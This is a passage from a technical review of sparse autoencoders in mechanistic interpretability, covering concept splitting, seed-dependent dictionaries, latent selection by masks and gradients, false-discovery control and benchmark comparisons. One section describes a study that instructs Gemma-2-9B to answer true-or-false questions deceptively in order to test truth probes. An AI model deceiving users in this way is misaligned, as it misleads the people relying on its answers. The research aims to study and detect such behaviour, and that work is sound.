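Some concepts may not fit single directions at all. In the language model Mistral-7B, the months of the year lie roughly on a circle, and moving an activation around it changes which month the model predicts. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how many directions an SAE needs for such a concept. Suppose the concept fills a *d*-dimensional region, its activations have length *t*, and at most *k* latents may fire for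 it at once. If *k* is smaller than *d*, reconstructing every point to within an error ε takes at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where *C* does not depend on ε. For a fixed *k* and a small error, this number grows exponentially with the concept's dimension.

In the circle example, if only one latent may fire, the SAE has to cover the circle with lines through its centre. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 16 lines, and keeping it within 1% takes 158. If two latents may fire together, two directions at right angles reconstruct every point exactly. An ordinary SAE needs four directions because its latents cannot be negative.

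Most SAEs allow dozens of active latents, so the counting argument alone does not show that they must split a circle. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore add a second argument, based on the usual sparsity penalty. Two latents along perpendicular directions need a total activity of 1.41 times a point's length to represent a point halfway between them, while a single latent pointing at it needs a total activity equal to its length. They prove that adding such a direction can lower the penalised loss even when the existing directions already span the concept. The proof does not cover top-k SAEs.

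One remedy is to learn blocks of directions and apply sparsity to the blocks. Only the few strongest blocks are active on each input, and a penalty discourages blocks from using more dimensions than they need. In Mistral-7B, 77 latents of an ordinary SAE responded selectively to month names, compared with 8 blocks, and one block represented all the months as a circle in calendar order. With matched budgets in GPT-2, the block version showed less absorption but reconstructed activations less well.

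The whole block is then the natural unit for a causal search, because swapping it changes March to August in one step. Swapping only one of many month latents usually makes just part of that change.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and kept the data and their order the same. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

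Two SAEs trained with different seeds on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 latents, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds on the Pythia layer, an average of about 35% of each SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A search for latents related to countries could select this one in one dictionary and find no similar latent in another.

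Agreement fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number allowed to fire, and rose with longer training. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs. These results help explain why earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 reported that more than 90% of latents were shared.

A causal search may be reliable even if the latents of two dictionaries agree poorly. The dictionaries could divide a concept differently, but several latents from each could together push the activation in the same direction. Testing this requires repeating the causal experiment with dictionaries trained from several seeds, which few studies do.

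### Fifteen dictionaries for an astronomy model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, did repeat the experiment. The model, AION-1, estimates properties of galaxies from telescope images and catalogue data. One of its inputs is a mask marking where the survey's software detected an object. Moving the mask by 25 pixels, with the image unchanged, reduced the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79%.

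Kendiukhov looked for an internal direction that would undo this error. The simplest candidate is the difference in means, which is the average activation with the correct mask minus the average with a displaced one. If this direction represents "an object is present here", adding it to the activations in the middle of the encoder should restore the brightness estimate. The direction's score is the share of the lost brightness it restores.

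The alternative candidates came from SAEs. Kendiukhov trained nine, one for each combination of three sizes (2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents) and three sparsity levels (16, 32 and 64 active latents), then trained two more at each size with the middle sparsity level and different seeds, for a total of 15. For each SAE, Kendiukhov built a direction from the latents that fired much more with the correct mask than with the displaced one. All the directions had the same length when added, so none could do better merely by being a larger change.

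| Source of the direction | Share of the error undone |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 13.4% |
| 15 SAEs | 26.0% to 74.7% (median 52.2%) |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
| Principal component analysis | 68.1% to 73.4% |

Every SAE beat the random vector, so the latents carried information about the mask. But only two of the fifteen SAEs beat the difference in means, which takes a single subtraction to compute. Only one, with 32,768 latents and 16 active, beat principal component analysis with the same number of components.

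Three SAEs that differed only in their seed, each with 2,048 latents and 32 active, undid 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5% of the error. This 18.4-point spread is larger than the 12-point gap between the median SAE and the difference in means, so a study with a single seed could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about either method.

Reconstruction quality did not help identify the dictionaries that undid the most error. The dictionary with the best reconstruction left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and undid 53.5% of the error. The SAE that undid the most error left 6.7% of the variance unexplained, and only 10.5% of its latents were alive.

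A restricted causal search copies values from a source and chooses latents by their causal effect, whereas Kendiukhov added one fixed vector to every input and chose latents by their activity. A learned mask might have chosen better latents and narrowed the spread between seeds. The 18.4-point spread is therefore not an estimate for language models, but studies of restricted search that use only one seed cannot rule out a similar spread.

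### Overlapping directions

Even when a search picks the right latent, intervening on it can disturb other concepts. If the decoder directions of two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along the first also adds 3 units along the second, and later layers may respond to both.

Some overlap is unavoidable when 65,536 latent directions share Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. By a standard lower bound, the typical cosine similarity between them is at least about 0.02. That much overlap would be harmless for any one pair, but real dictionaries contain clusters of directions that overlap far more.

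Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive a limit on the resulting error in a simplified linear model. After an edit of size δ to one of *n* latents, the average error in the output is at most

$$\text{baseline} + c\,\delta^2\,(n-1)\,\mu,$$

where μ is the mean squared cosine similarity between pairs of directions and *c* depends on how strongly the features affect the output. The baseline is the error that overlap causes before any edit. Halving μ halves the limit on the extra error, while doubling the edit quadruples it.

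They then trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlap, froze the decoder, and fine-tuned the language model to work with the SAE in place. In 3,960 tests on maths word problems, they replaced the latent for one first name with the latent for another. The model used the new name 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without one. It solved about as many problems with the strongest penalty as without one.

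The evidence that the rest of the text changed less is weaker. The overlap between the original and edited answers rose only from 0.763 to 0.773, and two milder penalties lowered it. Miller and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model itself. Their method may suit someone who wants a model that is easy to edit, but a search in the fine-tuned model does not show how the original represents names.

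### Remedies

Nested dictionaries, or Matryoshka SAEs, address splitting and absorption. During training, the SAE reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with more added each time. The first group cannot rely on the specific latents added later, so a general latent such as "starts with S" has to stay active on "short". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) summarises results from SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, nested dictionaries showed substantially less splitting and absorption than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. They can still contain redundant latents and vary between training runs.

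To find latents that persist across retraining, Martin-Linares and Ling trained a nested SAE, estimated each latent's effect on the model's next-token predictions, and kept as a core the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect. They copied the core's encoder directions into a new SAE, trained the rest from scratch, and repeated the process. After seven rounds, 197 of about 65,000 latents were in both of the last two cores. New SAEs built around these 197 scored better than ordinary nested SAEs on several measures, including absorption and RAVEL, but their latents were much harder to interpret at the sparsest settings.

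The distilled core fixes only what each latent detects, so a latent's decoder direction can change from one SAE to the next. A causal result for a core latent in one SAE therefore still needs testing in another.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) aims more directly at stability. It requires the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal one, which keeps the two directions from drifting too far apart. This removed nearly all dead latents and made dictionaries from different seeds more alike in Gemma 2 2B. On a test of removing a misleading correlation from a classifier, aligned SAEs did better than ordinary ones at every sparsity level in Pythia 160M. In Gemma, ordinary SAEs were slightly ahead up to about 110 active latents, and aligned SAEs were ahead beyond that.

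Aligned training requires each latent's read and write directions to have an inner product of one, but this does not prevent absorption. Let *s* and *w* be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and the word "short", so that "short" is represented by *s* + *w*. One latent reads *s* − *w* and writes *s*, and another reads √2·*w* and writes (*s* + *w*)/√2. Both satisfy the constraint, yet the first does not activate on "short" and the second reconstructs it perfectly on its own. Researchers may therefore need to combine aligned training with a nested dictionary.

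### Groups, sizes and seeds

Researchers should test groups of latents as well as single ones. If IIA on held-out pairs keeps rising as they add latents one at a time, this suggests that the dictionary has split the concept. When a swap fails, they can check whether the selected latents were inactive and which other latent had the largest effect, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". If including that latent raises *Cause* but lowers *Iso*, the dictionary has probably merged two concepts, and selecting more latents will not separate them. Each added latent also makes it easier for the search to overfit, so researchers should report the group's size with its score.

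The same search should be run on dictionaries of at least two or three sizes. A concept that appears only in the larger dictionary was probably missing from the smaller one. If *Iso* gets worse as the dictionary grows, the extra latents may be combining the concept with others.

Seeds need at least as much care. In Kendiukhov's three runs, the results for the first two seeds differed by 1.1 points, so a researcher who stopped there would have called the result stable. Public dictionaries may not provide independent seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between those dictionaries may partly reflect their shared starting point. Brzozowski and Chung likewise attribute the reported stability of another design, the archetypal SAE, to shared initialisation.

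Dictionaries from different seeds are better compared by the total change that each selection of latents makes to the same base activation. Comparing individual latents by name or number is not useful when most have no match in the other dictionaries. If the total changes point in nearly the same direction and reach similar scores, the result does not depend on how any one dictionary divided the concept.

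## Choosing latents by their causal effect

Once researchers have checked a dictionary and frozen it, they still have to pick a few latents out of tens of thousands. They could swap each latent alone, but with 16,384 latents and 1,000 pairs of inputs this takes about 16 million runs of the model, and it doesn't measure the effect of swapping several latents together. In practice they train a mask over all the latents at once, estimate each latent's effect from gradients, or rank latents by how their activity varies with the concept. Ranking by activity takes the least compute, but it involves no intervention.

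### Learned masks

Gradient descent cannot train the switches of a learned mask if each is simply on or off, because it needs small adjustments to have small effects. Training therefore starts with switches that can be partly on. In the version that Chaudhary and Geiger used, it goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on a base and a source input, and encode both activations to get the latent values $f_b$ and $f_s$.
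2. Give each latent an adjustable number, and collect these numbers in a vector $m$.
3. Divide $m$ by a temperature $T$ and apply the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a setting between 0 and 1.
4. Mix the two sets of latent values according to the settings:

$$f = \big(1-\sigma(m/T)\big)\odot f_b + \sigma(m/T)\odot f_s,$$

where ⊙ means that each latent has its own setting. At 0 the latent keeps its base value, and at 1 it takes its source value.

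5. Decode the mixture, let the model finish, and compute the cross-entropy loss against the answer that the algorithm predicts, using both country and continent prompts.
6. Adjust $m$ by gradient descent, leaving the model and the dictionary unchanged, and lower $T$ as training goes on.

As the temperature falls, each switch moves toward 0 or 1. A latent with $m = 0.5$ has a setting of 0.62 at $T = 1$ and 0.993 at $T = 0.1$, while one with $m = -0.5$ goes from 0.38 to 0.007. At the end, the researcher rounds the settings to 0 or 1 and should score the rounded mask, since a mask that worked with partly swapped latents may stop working after rounding.

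Papers call the method DBM but expand the abbreviation differently. Chaudhary and Geiger use "Differential Binary Masking", as does *Causal Abstraction*, while Mueller and colleagues use "Desiderata-Based Masking".

The loss above has no term for the size of the selection, which matters because of how the gradient works:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_i} = \frac{1}{T}\,\sigma'(m_i/T)\,\big(f_{s,i}-f_{b,i}\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}.$$

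If a latent has the same value on the base and the source in every training pair, the gradient for its switch is always zero, so the switch stays at its initial setting. This does no harm in training, but it can make the selection larger than necessary and may change the answer on new prompts where the latent does fire. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026), which trains masks over neurons, adds a penalty on the sum of the switch settings. The same penalty on latents would turn these switches off.

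The choice of test pairs matters as much as the loss. Chaudhary and Geiger had 40 cities, which gave 1,600 base–source pairs for each concept. To give the SAEs the best chance, they split the pairs at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Because the same cities appear in both the training and test pairs, a good score does not show that the selected latents work for a new city.

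### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching replaces millions of separate swaps with an estimate from calculus. Let $M(h)$ be a number read off the model's output, such as the logit of the source's answer minus that of the base's. A backward pass, the computation that normally trains a network, gives the gradient $\nabla M$, which contains the effect of a small change in every coordinate of the activation. The estimated effect of swapping latent *i* alone is

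$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \big(f_i(x_s)-f_i(x_b)\big)\; d_i \cdot \nabla M(h_b).$$

The same gradient is used for every latent, so each prompt pair needs one backward pass on the base and one forward pass on the source. Each latent's estimate then requires only a multiplication. The estimate is also the rate at which $M$ changes as latent *i*'s switch starts to turn on while all the others are off. Mask training uses the same information but recalculates it as other switches move.

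That difference matters when one latent's effect depends on another. Suppose $M$ is the product of two latents, both 0 on the base and 1 on the source. Swapping both raises $M$ from 0 to 1, but swapping either one alone has no effect, and both gradient estimates are zero. Training a mask whose switches start halfway on would identify both latents, because each has an effect while the other is partly on.

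The estimate can also be wrong for a single latent if the output does not change in a straight line. If $M = a^2$ and a swap moves $a$ from 1 to 3, the true change is 8, but the gradient at the start is 2 and the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a correction that adds the effect of curvature:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

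where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. In the example the extra term is 4, which gives the right answer. The correction takes about three times as long as a normal backward pass. For large swaps, researchers can divide the change into *K* steps and correct each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/*K*².

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 0 supports the estimate, while a score near 1, as in the example, means the error may be as large as the estimate. Earlier fixes accounted only for curvature in the component under test. Across three model families, the curvature of the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with the component's curvature. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step correction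 reduced the error by up to 82%.

They did not measure how much an SAE encoder would add to the error. With additive swaps, it should add none, because the encoder only determines how far to move along each decoder direction and the gradient starts from the original activation. Mueller and colleagues tested a different refinement, which averages gradients from several points between the base and the source.

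### Latents that correlate but do nothing

Selecting latents by correlation requires no gradients. Researchers can compare a latent's average activity on inputs with and without the concept, or train a linear probe on all the latents and keep those with large weights, as Huang and colleagues did for RAVEL.

Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found an early sign that a latent can track a concept without affecting what the model writes. They trained small transformers on artificial languages with known grammars, so they knew which concepts the models needed. In one language, made up of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, a model has to track how many more expressions will complete the sequence. One latent was active exactly when a single expression remained. They fixed it at zero, at its largest observed value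 and at the negative of that value while the model wrote. In the four examples they list, the model still wrote the required 4, 1, 2 and 8 expressions. A latent for adjectives in a simplified English grammar likewise had no visible effect on the share of adjectives or on grammaticality.

They concluded that these latents were merely correlated with the concepts. Changing one latent cannot rule out that others carry the same information and compensate for the change, but in either case that latent alone does not control the count.

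In larger models, many latents detect a pattern in the input without promoting related words in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave latents in Gemma 2 models an input score for the first property and an output score for the second. A latent in layer 8 fired on forms of "primary" but barely raised their probability when amplified, while one in layer 22 strongly promoted "hair" although it fired most strongly on other tokens. Latents rarely scored high on both measures. Removing those with low output scores raised a steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

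The output score suits steering, where the aim is to make the model write about a topic. It is less suitable for finding a causal variable, because a latent for a city's country may affect the answer only through later layers. Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two kinds of selection. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used an existing linear probe for truth. They ranked the 16,384 latents twice, once by how well each decoder direction lined up with the probe and once using the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 of each ranking shared only 12 latents, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing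 sets of the same size that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%.

The contrast was weaker on new data. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. They also trained a mask to reproduce the probe's reading from the latents' actual activity. This training involved no interventions on the model, yet removing the mask's top 16 latents changed 17.6% of the answers. Correlational information can therefore be useful, but a probe's direction alone is a poor guide.

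### Why observed activations cannot settle the effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) gives a general reason for these failures. Data collected by running prompts show how the output varies across naturally occurring activations. An intervention may move the activation in a direction along which those activations never differ, and the data then can't show how the intervention affects the output.

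In the three-neuron network, for example, the second neuron is zero on every input. The original network gives that neuron an output weight of 2 and the altered one gives it 100, but both networks have the same activations and output on every input. Any correlation, probe or significance test computed from these must therefore also be the same. Yet adding 1 to the second neuron raises the output by 2 in the original network and by 100 in the altered one.

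The general proof works the same way. Let $F$ be the function from activations to outputs, $h_1$ an observed activation, and $\zeta$ a direction at right angles to every difference between observed activations. The function

$$F_{\zeta}(h) = F(h) + \zeta\cdot(h-h_1)$$

agrees with $F$ on every observed activation but has a different slope along $\zeta$. If the average edit lies even partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary, some choice of $\zeta$ gives the intervention any first-order effect at all, positive or negative. To avoid this conclusion, a researcher would need grounds for ruling out such functions in advance.

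Guo and colleagues found that a median of more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the observed directions. This figure depends heavily on their design, because they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. No such group had more than eleven prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten directions, and a larger sample would cover more. In any case, researchers who have the model's weights can compute the missing slope with a backward pass.

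### Three reasons why a probe and a gradient disagree

Guo and colleagues then ask how far off a probe is. For each latent, they fit a line that predicts the output from the activation's projection on the latent's decoder direction at the last token. The slope of this line implies a certain change for any edit. They call this change $\rho$, and they call the average gradient estimate for the same edit $\alpha$. The gap splits exactly into three terms:

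$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e.$$

The Stein residual, $s$, arises because the slope fitted across prompts can differ from the model's average slope at those prompts. The omitted-variable term, $c$, arises when something else varies along with the latent but does not move during the intervention. The edit–gradient covariance, $e$, arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is also more sensitive. The paper gives an example in which each term accounts for the whole gap:

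| Term | Activation and output | Edit | Probe, $\rho$ | Gradient, $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | *x* is −1 or 1, output *x*³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | Two coordinates always equal, output is the second | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | *x* is 0 or 2, output *x*²/4 | Set *x* to 0 | −½ | −1 |

In the omitted-variable example, the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly but has no effect on it, which makes it the kind of false positive a causal search should avoid. The covariance example also shows a weakness of gradients. Setting *x* to 0 lowers the output by 1 on one input and doesn't change it on the other, so the true average effect is −½. The probe's estimate is correct, but the gradient's is off by a factor of two because the output curves between *x* = 2 and *x* = 0.

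### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues compared the two predictions in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one public residual-stream SAE per model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, completing arithmetic problems and identifying indirect objects. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others for evaluation. They selected many of the latents with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how strongly a latent is associated with the output while allowing for correlations among latents.

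For these latents, the median gradient estimate was 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe's slope. Among latents chosen instead for having the steepest slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times larger than the measured effect of steering the model. The gradient was closer than the slope to the steering result in all 380 cases. This is unsurprising, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Larger steps are a better test. At a step equal to the latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign in at least 93% of cases for every model. At five times that step, the gradient estimate was off by more than half its own value in most cases.

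Removing single latents is more relevant to a causal search, since it makes a change of realistic size. The table gives the share of nonzero effects whose sign each method predicted correctly:

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's scores are below 50% because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever a latent is inactive there, even if the latent is active earlier in the prompt. It therefore often misses an effect rather than systematically predicting the wrong sign. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens removed nearly all of these zero predictions, but the resulting probes still disagreed with the sign of the gradient estimate in 16% to 54% of cases and usually overstated its size.

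Gradients also predicted the size of a latent's effect less accurately than its sign. Their correlation with the measured effects was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models. They are therefore better suited to shortlisting latents than to ranking those on the shortlist.

Choosing latents by their causal effect also changed which ones were selected. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that FDFI ranked first raised this to 0.353, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results and present it only as an illustration.

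Their systematic comparison selected up to ten latents per task and removed them on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was not statistically significant. The comparison measures only how much the answer's probability changes, so a latent whose removal disrupts processing of the whole prompt would also score well. A search for a country variable therefore still needs interchange interventions and *Iso* prompts.

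### Chance hits and knockoffs

Searching a large dictionary also produces associations by chance. If a researcher tests 32,768 latents at the usual 5% significance threshold and none is relevant, about 1,638 will pass. If 100 latents are relevant and all of them pass, the irrelevant ones will make up about 94% of the hits. The usual strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives a threshold of about 0.0000015, which may exclude real but modest associations.

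Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among the latents selected. The method gives every latent an artificial copy, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the latents, but their construction ignores the labels. A classifier then receives the latents and the knockoffs together, and each latent gets the score

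$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the knockoff. An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by at least *t* therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones win by at least *t*. For a target rate *q*, the method uses the smallest *t* for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}\le q.$$

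Enkhbayar applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 latents in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. It needs more examples than latents, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active latents. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method kept 129. By the formula, at most 11 latents can have scored below their knockoffs by at least the threshold.

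The guarantee is exact only if the knockoffs come from the true joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar approximated this distribution with a Gaussian, but SAE latents are never negative and are usually zero, so the actual error rate may differ from 10%. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would be a useful check, because every latent it selected would be a false hit. Even an exact guarantee applies only to the average over many repetitions, so the share of false hits among these 129 latents could be higher than 10%.

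The procedure tests only for association, although Enkhbayar calls the selected latents "genuine" and contrasts them with spurious correlations. It never intervenes on the model, and the labels describe the reviews rather than the model's answers, so a latent could pass even if Pythia never used it. The paper also suggests that the 383 rejected latents are noise, but the method limits only false positives, so it may have missed some relevant latents. If a dictionary splits a concept between two nearly identical latents, neither adds much information beyond the other, and both may be rejected. The initial filter also removed more than 98% of the dictionary. Some latents that fire on only 5% to 7% of the inputs survived it, but Enkhbayar acknowledges that it may miss important latents that fire rarely, as one for a single country might.

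### From shortlist to confirmation

Because gradients can score the whole dictionary, researchers can use them first and run the more compute-intensive tests on only a few latents. They average the gradient estimates over the training pairs, separately for *Cause* and *Iso* prompts, and should keep a generous number of latents, perhaps 200. Zhang and Wang similarly recommend screening every component with attribution patching, flagging doubtful estimates with the reliability score, and applying the correction only to those. To catch latents that work only in combination, researchers can also compute gradients partway between the base and the source.

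The shortlist may miss parts of a split concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing only the latents with the highest statistical scores was not best for steering, and that latents whose directions were similar to a probe's often worked about equally well. Adding the close neighbours of high-scoring latents takes little extra work at this stage. Candidates can also come from a subspace that DAS has already found.

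The researcher then uses interventions to decide which latents to keep. Swapping 200 latents one at a time on 1,000 pairs takes 200,000 runs instead of 16 million, and a mask over the same 200 can test them jointly. The researcher should add a sparsity penalty to the mask and use validation pairs to choose the penalty's strength.

Selecting by intervention can still overfit, so the last step is to fix the selection and test it once on fresh prompts. For one fixed selection tested on 1,000 independent pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 4 percentage points, compared with 9 points when the researcher can choose any 10 latents using 5,000 pairs. The fresh prompts should include new cities, new templates, and pairs that separate correlated concepts. For example, swapping Berlin into a prompt about Vienna should change the country but leave the language as German. If the researcher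 changes the selection after seeing the result, the next test needs another set of fresh prompts.

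## Comparisons with neurons and with unrestricted search

Even a good score on fresh prompts is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a search over plain neurons might do as well without a dictionary. Several studies have therefore applied the same causal test to latents, neurons and DAS, and the latents have mostly done worse than the other two.

Huang and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind when they introduced RAVEL. In Llama2-7B they tested SAE latents, principal components, a probe, masks over neurons, and DAS. The best method was a multi-task version of DAS, which trains on both prompts whose answer should change and prompts whose answer should not. But they selected latents and principal components with a classifier, whereas they trained the neuron masks and DAS on interventions. A poor result for latents could therefore reflect how they were chosen as much as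 the latents themselves.

### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger removed that difference by using interventions to train masks for every set of features. Because GPT-2 small is poor at geography, they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only cities with one-token names whose country and continent the model predicted correctly. This left the 40 cities mentioned earlier and 3,200 interventions across the two variables. They intervened on the residual stream at the city's token.

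They tested four public dictionaries: a top-k SAE from OpenAI, a standard SAE by Joseph Bloom, and two of the end-to-end SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained at Apollo Research. The table gives the results, as percentages, at layer 1 for swaps that should change the country but not the continent. The last column is the share of the model's city knowledge that remains when the plain reconstruction replaces the activation.

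| Features | Country changes | Continent stays | Disentangle score | City knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |
| Apollo SAE (output only) | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Apollo SAE (output and later activations) | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |

At layer 5, the country scores were 94 for DAS, 73 for neurons, 70 for the OpenAI SAE, 64 for the Bloom SAE and 44 for both Apollo SAEs. Swapping the continent gave nearly the same ranking. Only the OpenAI SAE scored about as well as neurons across the layers.

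Poor reconstruction explains some of these losses but not all. At layer 5, the Apollo SAEs kept 83% and 84% of the city knowledge, more than the Bloom SAE's 77%, but still scored 20 points lower. Two results at layer 1 are also hard to reconcile. The model could use only 1% of one SAE's reconstructions, yet swaps inside those reconstructions produced the right country 86% of the time. The swaps may have kept the base's error term while the knowledge test discarded it, but the main text does not mention an error term.

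The neuron baseline is weaker than it looks. The mask swapped 89% of the neurons to change the country and only 12% to change the continent. Swapping every neuron in the first case, or none in the second, would give the correct country on every pair and the correct continent only when the two cities share one. If a little under half of the pairs share a continent, either approach would score about 73. The neuron masks may therefore have done very little to separate country from continent, in which case the OpenAI SAE matched a method that barely works.

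DAS's score has a different weakness, because its training and test pairs contain the same 40 cities. Across two kinds of prompt, these give about 80 activation vectors. DAS learned a rotation and a mask together, and swapped 76% of the 768 rotated coordinates to change the country. A linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling of 80 vectors in 768 dimensions, so DAS may partly have learned these particular cities. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that separate linear subspaces encode country and continent. That may well be true, but establishing it would require testing DAS on cities that were not in its training data.

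### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, covers more tasks and newer models. Its causal-variable track includes two multiple-choice tasks. In one, the model must name the colour of an object described in the prompt. The other, ARC (Easy), consists of school science questions. Both tasks have two variables, the position of the right option in the list (the order) and the letter printed beside that option.

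Suppose the right option is second in the base prompt and fourth in the source prompt, and the two prompts use different letters. Swapping the order should make the model give the letter of the base's fourth option. Swapping the letter should make it give the source's letter, regardless of that option's position. A third task is two-digit addition, where the variable is the carried 1. The track also includes cities from RAVEL. Half of those prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another.

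Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions at every layer of the residual stream and kept the best position for each layer. They used learned masks to choose the neurons, principal components and latents. The table gives the average IIA over layers, with the best layer in brackets. It covers every combination for which they reported a result with latents.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole vector |
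|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour question, order | Gemma 2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Colour question, order | Llama 3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Colour question, letter | Gemma 2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Colour question, letter | Llama 3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| ARC, order | Gemma 2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
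| ARC, order | Llama 3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| ARC, letter | Gemma 2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| ARC, letter | Llama 3.1 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Addition, carry | Gemma 2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Addition, carry | Llama 3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| RAVEL, continent | Gemma 2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
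| RAVEL, continent | Llama 3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL, country | Gemma 2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| RAVEL, country | Llama 3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| RAVEL, language | Gemma 2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
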